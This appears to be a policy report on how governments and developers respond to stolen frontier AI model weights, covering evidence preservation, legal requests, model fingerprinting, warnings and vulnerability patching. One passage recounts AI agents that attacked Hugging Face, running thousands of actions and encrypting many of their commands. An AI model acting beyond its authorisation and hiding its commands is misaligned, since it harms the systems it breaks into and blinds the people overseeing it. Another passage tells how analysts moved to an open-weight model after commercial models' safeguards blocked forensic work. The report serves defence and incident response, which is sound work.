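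After a theft, officials can also compare, without using numbers, how fast a measure loses value with how fast the evidence improves. Climate policy involves a similar comparison. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when knowledge grows fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

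Biased estimates are probably more dangerous than imprecise ones. An official who already wants sanctions can set C low. A government can reduce this risk by estimating some of the quantities before any theft. How long providers keep their logs, and how much harm accusing the wrong state would do, depend little on the particular break-in. After a theft, officials would mainly have to estimate p.

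A second objection is that postponed measures may never be taken. Ministers move on to the next crisis, allies lose interest, and the official who was going to revisit the decision changes jobs. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a postponed decision is a real option only if there is a credible right to take it later, a limit to the losses and a meaningful choice still to make.

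The test can account for the risk that the government never returns to a postponed decision. Suppose that sanctions on the right state are worth 100 units now and 98 later, with p and C as in the table. On the simple formula, acting now is worth 70 and acting later 93, so waiting is better only if the chance that the government will return to the decision is above about 75 per cent (about 45 per cent on the fuller formula). In some governments, that chance would be below 75 per cent.

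The government can make a later decision on sanctions more likely by naming an official to make it, setting a date and having the legal papers drafted while investigators work. On that date the official should have to impose the sanctions, drop them or explain in writing what further evidence is worth waiting for. Triggering the sanctions automatically at the deadline would lose the benefit of waiting.

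The third objection is more serious for the simple form of the test, which considers measures one at a time, because one fast measure can undermine another. A public warning may alert a thief who didn't know that anyone had noticed the theft. The thief can then wipe a rented server, move the files and make more copies, and investigators lose the trail. Even a correct warning can cause this harm, so it doesn't belong in C, which covers only the harm from mistakes. Officials have to add it to the right-hand side as a separate term.

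Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying a public warning by a day loses 30 units and avoids 5 units of expected error. On the simple test, the government should publish today. But if publishing today would also destroy 40 units' worth of evidence that investigators could secure by tomorrow, the benefit of waiting rises to 45 units and the warning should wait. Delaying a private warning to a few defenders might lose 25 units, while sending it today might put only 10 units' worth of evidence at risk. With the same 5 units of expected error added, the benefit of waiting is 15 units, so the private warning should go out today.

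The original theory doesn't cover this problem. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. After a theft, a warning can change what investigators learn. Thieves react to warnings, which can endanger evidence, but a defender who receives one may also search old logs and find an address that helps investigators trace the thief. Officials therefore have to ask the investigators what evidence a warning would endanger, and for how long. If investigators can copy a rented server within three hours, protecting the evidence on it doesn't justify delaying a warning for three days.

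## What can still be traced, preserved or intercepted?

In the first hours after a theft, investigators look for the stolen copy and for evidence of who took it and where it went. Much of this is on machines owned by third parties, such as a cloud company or a small hosting firm abroad. It can be lost by accident when a logging system overwrites its oldest entries every night or a rental period ends. What a government can preserve depends on how long each kind of evidence lasts and whom the government can require to keep it.

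### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a rule that Brezinski and Killalea set out in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (2002). The table applies this rule to a theft of weights. The lifetimes are rough estimates, and a careful thief can shorten any of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
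| Memory of a running machine | The intruder's programs, passwords and encryption keys | Until someone restarts the machine or turns it off |
| Live connections | Where a machine is sending data right now | Seconds to minutes after the connection closes |
| Rented machines | Stolen files, tools, traces of the next destination | Until the thief cancels the rental, which takes minutes |
| Network-flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much | Days to months, if someone has switched recording on |
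| Cloud logs | Which account did what | Often 30 to 400 days by default |
| Backups | Earlier states of disks and logs | Weeks to years |

A server's memory is short-lived, but it can be important evidence. Suppose investigators find a rented server holding one very large file that the thief has encrypted. If they copy the memory while the machine is running, they may find the key, open the file and confirm that it is the model. If someone cuts the power first, they may have only an unreadable file of about the right size.

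Network-flow records, like an itemised phone bill, list the addresses, times and amounts of data but not the contents. They are unusually helpful after a theft of weights, because a terabyte going to an address the company has never dealt with is easy to spot. Full recordings of traffic would show more, but recording one 10-gigabit connection running at full speed would fill 108 terabytes of storage a day. Under rules the White House budget office issued in 2021, which don't bind private developers, federal agencies must keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18, but full traffic recordings for only 72 hours.

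Default cloud logs may not record the theft itself. Amazon and Microsoft keep a history of administrative actions for 90 days by default, and Google keeps its equivalent for 400 days. But none of the three companies records every read of a stored file by default, and an intruder with a stolen password could take the weights by reading the files. A frontier developer has probably turned on this extra logging, but a small company whose cloud account the thief passed the weights through may not have.

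NIST, the American standards agency, finalised its current guidance on security incidents in April 2025. The guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), treats incident response as part of an organisation's general risk management and leaves most of the technical detail to other documents. CISA was more specific in a 2020 joint advisory with Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. They warned against cleaning up affected machines before responders have saved the contents of the machines' memory, and recommended keeping important logs for at least a year.

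The most useful thing an official can do in the first call to the developer may be to ask it to avoid restarting anything, suspend automatic deletion, and copy the logs to a system the intruder can't reach. A developer that wants help can do all of this without a legal order.

### How quickly logs give an answer

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face gives some idea of how fast investigators can work when the logs survive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, covering the attack itself (11–13 July) and the preparations for it. Analysts took the actions from logs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that the attacking agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, but the analysts deciphered most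 of them.

Hugging Face says language models cut the analysis from days to hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an analyst submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. A government forensic team would benefit from having such a model installed before an incident.

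Identifying the culprit took longer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected too. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in an internal OpenAI investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible, a week after the last recovered action.

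The answer came from comparing what the two companies knew. A thief won't help in this way, but a developer, its cloud providers and the government can still share addresses and account names on the first day.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that nothing left. That conclusion is safer for weights than for a small database, because a terabyte is hard to hide in flow records, but it holds only for recorded connections.

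### Making an American provider keep its records

If the trail leads to an American host, investigators can immediately send a preservation request under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*). The request doesn't need a judge's approval, and it binds providers of communication and remote computing services. The provider must keep the material for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90.

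An official can send such a request within minutes. Google, for example, accepts them online or by email. It is less certain how soon a provider will act, because the statute sets no deadline in hours and a small host may have nobody on duty on a Sunday.

A preservation request covers only data the provider already has. It can't make the provider start recording traffic or recover a server the thief has deleted. The provider saves a copy, but the thief still controls the rented server and can keep sending the weights elsewhere. To intercept the weights, someone has to disconnect the server, which the provider can usually do under its own terms of service once it has reason to believe that a customer is storing stolen files.

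Seeing what the provider has kept takes further legal steps:

- A subpoena, which a prosecutor can obtain without a judge's prior approval, yields the customer's name, address, session times, network addresses and means of payment. These may lead to the thief's next server, or at least to the next false name.
- A court order yields other records about the customer, but not the contents of files. The government has to offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
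- A warrant, which requires probable cause, yields the files themselves. The statute sometimes allows a subpoena or court order instead, but then the government normally has to notify the customer first, and here the customer is the thief.

A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone or email, so a prepared prosecutor with good evidence may get one within hours. American warrants also reach data that American providers store abroad, so a staging server that Amazon runs in Frankfurt may be easier to search than one at a small German host. The provider can object within 14 days if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. It must preserve the data in the meantime.

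During an ongoing felony attack on a computer, specially designated officials can also have a provider start recording which addresses a server communicates with, as long as a court approves within 48 hours. Unlike a preservation request, this can reveal where the weights are going next.

The ACLU argues that investigators use preservation requests to have providers copy private accounts just in case. Its *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* reports that Facebook received 57,000 of these requests in the second half of 2018 but only about 34,000 pieces of legal process to search accounts. Tadayon's *Preservation Requests and the Fourth Amendment* examines the practice under the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. A court might one day require a warrant, but the ACLU itself notes an exception for urgent circumstances, which should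 cover a thief about to delete a server.

The ACLU also warns that follow-up warrants often take much longer than 90 days, so someone has to remember to renew the request. An espionage investigation could outlast even the second 90 days.

### When the host is abroad

The quickest formal way to reach foreign hosts is usually the network of contact points set up under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime with about 80 member states. The relevant article, reproduced in Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact Under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention*, requires each member's contact point to help other members preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects, or to do these things itself where its country's law allows.

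Suppose the weights have gone to a server in the Netherlands. An American official alerts the Dutch contact point, which has the host preserve its data for at least 60 days, the minimum under the treaty. If the host's records show that the connection ran through a provider in a third country, the Dutch authorities should disclose enough to identify that provider, and the official can then contact that country.

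The United States still has to make a formal request for legal assistance to receive the files themselves. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the treaty, has said that most measures taken through contact points must be followed by such a request, and these requests commonly take months. PILON's *Working with Service Providers*, a guide for law officers in the Pacific, says that an urgent request can sometimes be made orally and the paperwork sent later.

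The Council of Europe's *2024 Meeting of the 24/7 Network of Contact Points* (2024) reports that in a test of the network on 7 June 2023, more than 90 per cent of the member states answered within 24 hours and all within 30 hours. That is respectable for international law enforcement, but the test measured replies to a message, not how soon a host preserved anything. In 24 hours, a thief with a 1-gigabit connection could send a one-terabyte model to ten places. Officials should therefore call the host's security staff at the same time, because they can disconnect a server long before the paperwork arrives. The American Justice Department manages a parallel network under the G7, which has 101 members and can reach some countries outside the treaty.

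Russia and China are not on the Council of Europe's list of members, so no contact point in either country has a treaty duty to answer a request. A state that ordered a theft would also be unlikely to preserve evidence of it. Even a member can refuse a request that it considers political or a threat to its security. Some commercial hosts, including a few in cooperative countries, attract customers by ignoring complaints.

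Once the weights reach a machine beyond legal reach, investigators can secure only the evidence still within their jurisdiction, such as the flow records of the last cooperative host and the payment details of whoever rented the server. An intelligence service might break into the distant machine and delete the files, but that would be a covert operation against another state's territory, and the thief could have a second copy on an offline disk. If an insider carried the weights out on a disk, these providers have nothing to preserve, and the urgent measure is to stop the insider from leaving the country.

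### When someone can still catch the copy

Thieves often use a staging server because a large transfer to a well-known American cloud company attracts less attention than one to an unfamiliar address abroad. The weights may therefore sit for a while on a machine that a court or a cooperative company can reach, which gives defenders a chance to act.

Investigators intercepted stolen data in May 2021, after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. *Cyber sleuths blunted the pipeline hack* (Robertson and Turton, 2021) reports that the hackers stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data on a Thursday and stored it on servers in the United States, intending to pass it on to Russia. On the Saturday, private companies, including the operators of those servers, shut them down with help from several American agencies. Investigators retrieved the data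 before it went to Russia. The account relies on unnamed people involved in or briefed on the investigation.

Two days was a quick response, but the thieves could have moved the data much sooner. Sending 100 gigabytes takes 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The hackers also revealed themselves by locking Colonial's computers and demanding payment, so nobody had to discover the theft first. A thief who knows what frontier weights are worth would probably move them sooner and stay silent. The case shows that officials and companies can work together over a weekend, but it would be unwise to plan on having that much time.

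A New York case is closer to what happens without that luck. In August 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit attacked a group of hospitals and put their patient data on servers of Wasabi Technologies, a Boston storage company. The hospitals sued on 29 November, naming the unknown gang members as John Doe and Jane Doe. McGee (2024) explains in *Cloud Vendor Returns Stolen Hospital Data* that the hospitals sued to get a subpoena for Wasabi and never expected LockBit to answer. Wasabi handed over copies voluntarily, apparently by mid-January. The hospitals alleged in their complaint that the FBI already had copies.

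SC Magazine's *New York hospitals seek recovery of data stolen in cyberattack* quotes the hospitals' chief executive as saying that Wasabi had not known the data was there, and that Wasabi's systems also held data stolen from other organisations. A host usually has no reason to look inside its customers' files, so someone has to tell it which account to examine. If investigators have an address from the developer's flow records, they can do that in one phone call. Without an address, they could ask the big cloud companies to look for new accounts that received about the right amount of data at about the right time, though many innocent customers also move terabytes.

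The hospitals' lawyer, David Hoffman, wanted to know what patient data the gang had taken from the hospitals and what it might then have moved off Wasabi's servers. Getting a copy back answered only the first question, but that was worth a lawsuit because the hospitals had to tell patients what had been stolen. A developer already has its weights, so it gains little from a returned copy except proof of the theft and perhaps a lead.

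If the transfer to the staging server isn't finished, closing the connection may leave the thief with a model that doesn't work. If the developer encrypted the files and the thief didn't get the key, the thief can't run the model either, because modern encryption can't be broken by guessing. This protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, and the thief can keep the files and try to get the key later.

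The developer should check at once whether anyone unexpectedly used the weights' encryption key, and cut off any access the intruder might have to it. A new key protects future files, but the old key still opens the stolen ones. Once the developer has re-encrypted its own copies, it should destroy the old key. Encryption in storage doesn't help if the thief copied the weights from the memory of a machine running the model, where they are normally unencrypted.

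### Can the government delete the stolen files remotely?

The FBI has several times used court warrants to remove hackers' software from computers in the United States without first asking the owners. In early 2021, the Chinese group Hafnium and other hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small programs that let an intruder return. The FBI and CISA published a warning on 10 March, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. On 13 April the FBI copied and removed as many as it could. The Justice Department cautioned that owners might still have to fix the flaw and expel the hackers.

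A later operation targeted PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government used to control other people's computers. According to Courthouse News, in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that controlled the infected machines, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants that August, and by the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. The investigators used a deletion command built into PlugX, after tests showed that it did no other damage.

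Each operation removed identical programs from computers whose owners would have wanted them gone, and neither recovered stolen data. Weights on a thief's own machine would be harder to delete because they have no built-in deletion command and the thief will resist. Both operations were also slow. The Exchange operation came about a month after the warning, and the PlugX operation came nearly a year after the server was discovered. The precedent could still help if a thief had hidden pieces of the model on hijacked computers in the United States. A judge might then allow the FBI to delete those pieces, but the FBI would first have to find them.

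Seizing or deleting one copy of the weights doesn't rule out a second, which the thief may have sent straight from the developer's network to another country. There is probably no other copy if the developer's flow records show a single large transfer and the host's records show that the server received a terabyte and sent out almost nothing. But the thief may have used a connection that nobody monitored, so officials should keep warning potential victims until they have much better evidence than they are likely to get on the first day.

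### Whether to expel the intruder or watch

When an intruder is still inside the developer's network, defenders can shut every known way in at once or watch for a while to learn where the data is going. Official advice gives reasons for both. *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), since replaced by NIST's current guidance, warns that delay lets an intruder reach more systems. A company that knowingly leaves an intruder in place may also be liable if the intruder attacks others from its machines. But the joint advisory of 2020 lists blocking an intruder's known addresses too early as a common mistake. An intruder can easily get new addresses, and defenders may lose sight of one who still has another way in.

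Much of this conflict disappears if the defenders treat the weights and the intruder separately. They can stop the large transfer immediately, perhaps in a way that looks like an ordinary network fault, and leave the intruder some harmless access while they look for any other ways the intruder can get in. The intruder may see through the ruse, but the defenders will have kept the rest of the model. They can also record the staging server's connections, which reveal more about where the weights are going than anything inside the developer's network.

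The hardest case is a staging server that holds what may be the only stolen copy. Investigators will want to know where the thief means to send it, and a prosecutor may want to catch the recipient. To find out, they would have to let the transfer start, and a fast connection could complete it within hours. That risk can be reasonable in an ordinary criminal investigation, but with frontier weights, allowing the transfer would give up the one chance to undo the theft. The host should therefore disconnect the server from the network first, keep it powered on, and copy its memory and disk.

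Watching the intruder risks less once the weights have left. It is also more attractive, because the intruder may come back for another model or for the software needed to run the stolen one, and an overlooked way in would make that easy. Somebody still has to set a time limit, because investigators can always use another day. The developer and the FBI could agree in advance on who decides and how many hours the watching may last.

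### Recognising a stolen model later

Months after a theft, a model of doubtful origin may turn up on a foreign company's paid service or a criminal forum. A fingerprint can help establish whether it came from the stolen weights. The developer plants the fingerprint before any theft by training the model to give unusual answers to many secret questions. An investigator can later ask the suspect model those questions and count the planted answers, which an independently trained model would almost never give.

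Developers need many fingerprint questions, because each becomes useless once the thief discovers and blocks it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama without making it noticeably worse. Making fingerprints withstand a determined thief is a bigger problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while leaving the models useful. A fingerprint may therefore catch a careless thief, but failing to find one doesn't prove that a suspect's model wasn't stolen.

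Watermarks are statistical patterns in the text a model produces. Many methods create them by slightly changing how the software around the model chooses each word, so a thief who runs the weights with different software gets text without the watermark. Researchers can also train a watermark into the weights, but further training can weaken it.

A planted mark can help trace stolen weights only if the developer added it before the theft. If the developer plants a different fingerprint in the copy at each data centre, it might also be able to tell from a recovered model which site the weights came from.

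Some methods work without a planted mark. If investigators get the suspect model's weights, they can compare them with the original's using the statistical tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025), which assess whether two models came from separate training runs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a method that needs only the suspect model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to text. It looks for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data, so the developer must have kept a record of that order, preferably where the intruder couldn't delete it. Both teams tested their methods on open models much smaller than a frontier model, so their success rates may not carry over.

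Comparing the weights directly can also help a government distinguish theft from distillation before it accuses anyone, since a distilled model may answer like the original without sharing its weights. A match wouldn't show who copied the files or how many copies exist, and an intelligence service that runs the model only on its own closed network may never let outsiders test it.

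## Who has to be warned so that the stolen model does less harm?

If a government can't reach the stolen copy, it can still limit the damage by warning people in time. Other AI developers and their shared suppliers need to know how the thief got in, because the thief may be inside their networks too. Potential targets need to know what the model can do and, if it is good at hacking, which of their software it could break into.

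### Other developers may have the same intruder

Frontier developers rent machines from the same few cloud companies, build on much of the same free software and hire some of the same contractors. An intruder who gets into one of these suppliers can often reach several developers through it. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes two such attacks, both reported in one week in November. Attackers had put a password-stealing program into two releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. A suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a fix came out. A developer that lost its weights through a shared supplier could tell its rivals which supplier or software to check.

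A useful first warning fits on one page. It lists the indicators of compromise (addresses, file signatures and other traces that others can use to recognise the intruder), the entry route, the dates of the earliest and latest activity, and how sure the sender is of each. It might say that someone copied model weights between 3 and 9 March, that the files went to two listed addresses, and that the intruder probably came in through a contractor's remote-support account. Recipients need to know how sure the sender is because a laboratory can search its logs on a guess, but will want better evidence before shutting down a tool that hundreds of its staff use.

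The sender shouldn't wait for a complete account before giving a warning. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it released preliminary findings to help other defenders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Within an hour of receiving a warning, a recipient can search for the addresses it lists, turn off automatic log deletion and check for large outgoing transfers. Calling a cloud company may achieve more than calling ten of its customers, because the company can look for the intruder's addresses across all of its customers.

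Warning people by phone is safer than by email. If the intruder is already reading the receiving laboratory's email, a written warning shows them what investigators know. The warning should also leave out anything that would help whoever has the weights, such as whether the thief got the encryption key, because a rival developer could have bought the model or could employ someone who works for the thief.

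| Who can send the warning | Main advantage | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Has the evidence and can call within minutes | Lawyers, embarrassment and rivalry with the recipients |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information on threats | Depends on a member to report the theft |
| CISA | Can reach many suppliers at once and publish an alert | Usually needs the facts from the developer |
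| FBI | May know of other victims of the same intruder | Wants to protect its investigation |
| NSA | May spot the stolen files on a foreign network | Classification |

The developer should normally make the first calls, since everyone else in the table would have to wait for its evidence. Officials can then warn the companies it has missed or doesn't want to talk to. When the Forum announced its agreement, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a warning limited to the signatories would have missed xAI. If the developer refuses to warn anyone, the FBI or CISA can pass on the indicators without naming the developer.

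### What holds a warning up

A developer's lawyers may hesitate to approve a warning because customers and investors may use an early admission in a lawsuit, a message to outsiders may waive the confidentiality of legal advice, and competitors who exchange information may seem to be breaking antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency CISA) was meant to remove most of these worries. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the Act protects companies that share threat information with each other from antitrust liability. The Act also preserves legal privilege and trade secrets, exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information requests, and limits how federal agencies may use it.

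Most of a warning about stolen weights should count as a cyber threat indicator under the Act, which defines the term to include security flaws, methods of attack and a description of the information stolen. An assessment of what the stolen model can do fits that definition less clearly. To be protected from lawsuits for telling the government, the company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's reporting channel. A first call to the FBI may therefore not be protected, though the company can send the same facts through the channel straight afterwards.

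The Act's main weakness is that it keeps expiring. It lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November, then again in February 2026 after another short lapse. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the annual defence bill passed by the House would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to protect free speech, as a roadblock to otherwise bipartisan efforts. On 3 December, the Senate's majority leader began preparing a vote on a package that might include the defence bill, according to Richman (2026) in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. Congress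 had not passed a further extension by then, so the Act could have lapsed again by the time of a theft in mid-December.

A lapse would slow warnings more than stop them. Companies could still legally share most of this information, but with less protection if someone sued. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to concern them. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the 2025 lapse had only a limited effect on actual sharing. Still, a lawyer working out the legal position from scratch can easily take an afternoon. Developers can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance to share addresses, entry routes and software flaws in an emergency, but never prices, customers or launch plans.

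While the Act is in force, companies and agencies can share a great deal of information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American telephone networks. Cooperation between the companies and the FBI helped contain the group, and information went to 80 other countries where it had targeted networks.

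Classification delays warnings from the government to companies. If the NSA sees the weights on a foreign server, officials can usually tell a developer which address to look for without saying how they know. But even the address may reveal that the NSA can see that server, so someone has to weigh the value of the warning against the risk of exposing the source. It helps if each developer has a few employees with security clearance, and if the agency has decided beforehand who can approve an unclassified version of the warning at any hour.

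### The race to fix what the model can find

A model that is good at hacking can find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no fix because the software's maker doesn't yet know about them. If the model's developer has used it to look for such flaws, the developer will have a list of them. Even without that list, the thief can find many of the same flaws by running the stolen model on the same publicly available software.

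It is uncertain how many of the flaws on the developer's list the thief will also find, because a model's results vary from run to run and depend on its instructions and tools. There is some evidence that different people find the same flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, as having seen "a number of cases" in which another researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. The overlap would probably be even greater for a thief using the identical model. The developer's list of flaws is therefore the best available forecast of what the thief will find first, and the developer should send any unreported ones to the makers of the software.

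If the list is long, the developer can start with the most urgent flaws, which let an attacker into widely used software over the internet without a password. Among those, it can first report the ones its model found in the fewest attempts. If a flaw turned up in nearly every run, the thief will probably find it within days, while one that took thousands of attempts may stay hidden for months.

After a patch is published, users still have to install it, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Google found at least one group whose AI agent turns a new patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security. Users are also overwhelmed by the number of fixes. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, compared with a monthly average of about 100 in 2025. Hackaday notes that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued so far in 2026 were on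 CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

That list gives the government a quick way to help. If officials learn which flaws the stolen model finds easily, CISA can tell everyone which patches to install first without having to explain why. CISA can also set deadlines for federal civilian agencies, and in November it gave them three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH. It has no general power to order private companies to do the same.

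### What Project Glasswing can and can't do

Anthropic already has a system for getting AI-discovered flaws to the people who can fix them, called Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw, in an encryption library, would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June.

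Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after each project). On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
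| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight, leaving 4,458 unpatched. Even if all those patches came after the project's launch, maintainers averaged only about three a day, and fixing the rest at that pace would take four years. They would surely work faster after a theft, but probably not fast enough to fix thousands of flaws before the thief had the model running.

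The obvious flaws to send first are those that outside firms have confirmed but maintainers haven't heard about. Only 1,862 of the reported flaws had gone through outside review, so the backlog could contain as many as 4,147 confirmed flaws. The true number is probably lower, because others had already reported some of them and Anthropic may have sent some directly. Another 31,590 possible flaws had no outside review, and the developer couldn't sensibly send them all out in one night. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. A volunteer who has to read thousands of such reports may miss a serious flaw.

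VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggests. It counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. It also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The low rate of attacks is somewhat reassuring about public flaws, but it is weak evidence about unpublished ones, which a thief with the model could use while nobody else knew about them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Publishing those details before a patch exists would help attackers, but Anthropic could show them confidentially to CISA, which would need them anyway after a theft.

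Anthropic's normal deadlines for publishing software flaws are too slow for an emergency. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives software makers 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline falls to 30 days for serious flaws, 45 days for others, and seven days for those that attackers are already using. After a theft, Anthropic could treat the most serious findings as if attackers were already using them, since the policy lets it change the deadlines in exceptional circumstances. But a deadline only forces publication, which helps other criminals catch up with the thief if no patch is ready. Sending makers a proposed fix with each report and lending them engineers would work better.

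In July 2026, the federal government launched its own clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says it checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, which would help if a developer suddenly had thousands to send. But participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. At the launch, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The uncertainty about data protection is worrying because a central store of unpatched flaws would be nearly as attractive to a spy as the model. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that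 experts consider the government's promises overblown but think Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

### EternalBlue: a warning that came in time for those who acted on it

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers across a network without a password. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days.

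The warning gave Windows users a month to protect themselves before criminals could download the tool, and two months before WannaCry. The patch protected anyone who installed it from that method of attack. Without the warning, no fix would have existed when the Shadow Brokers published an attack that worked on hundreds of millions of computers.

Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. The health service's IT body had told them to patch in March and April. In June, a destructive program called NotPetya used EternalBlue again. The United States later attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya could also spread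 with stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

Some users had no patch to install, because Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and made a free fix generally available only after WannaCry struck. The March announcement also didn't mention that a thief had a working attack, so a busy administrator had little reason to treat this patch differently from the month's other critical ones. Disclosing the theft would have embarrassed the NSA and confirmed that the tool was genuine, but it might have persuaded more people to install the patch sooner.

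The NSA had kept the flaw secret because it was useful for spying, and American agencies still keep some flaws secret for that reason. If someone steals a model that is good at finding flaws, agencies should quickly reconsider which ones to keep secret, because the thief may now be able to find flaws that only the NSA had the skill to find before.

### FireEye: countermeasures on the first day

The security company FireEye handled a similar theft differently. On 8 December 2020 it announced that hackers, probably working for a state, had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It published more than 300 countermeasures with the announcement, mostly rules that security software could use to recognise the tools. It also listed the 16 known flaws that customers should patch to make the tools less effective. None of the stolen tools used a zero-day, so every flaw on the list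 already had a fix.

Defenders could load the detection rules the same day, but patching was slower. Two weeks later the security company Qualys counted about 7.5 million cases of the listed flaws on its customers' machines. No large wave of attacks using the stolen tools became public. The countermeasures may have made the tools useless, or the hackers may not have needed them, so the case is weak evidence that publishing countermeasures prevents attacks.

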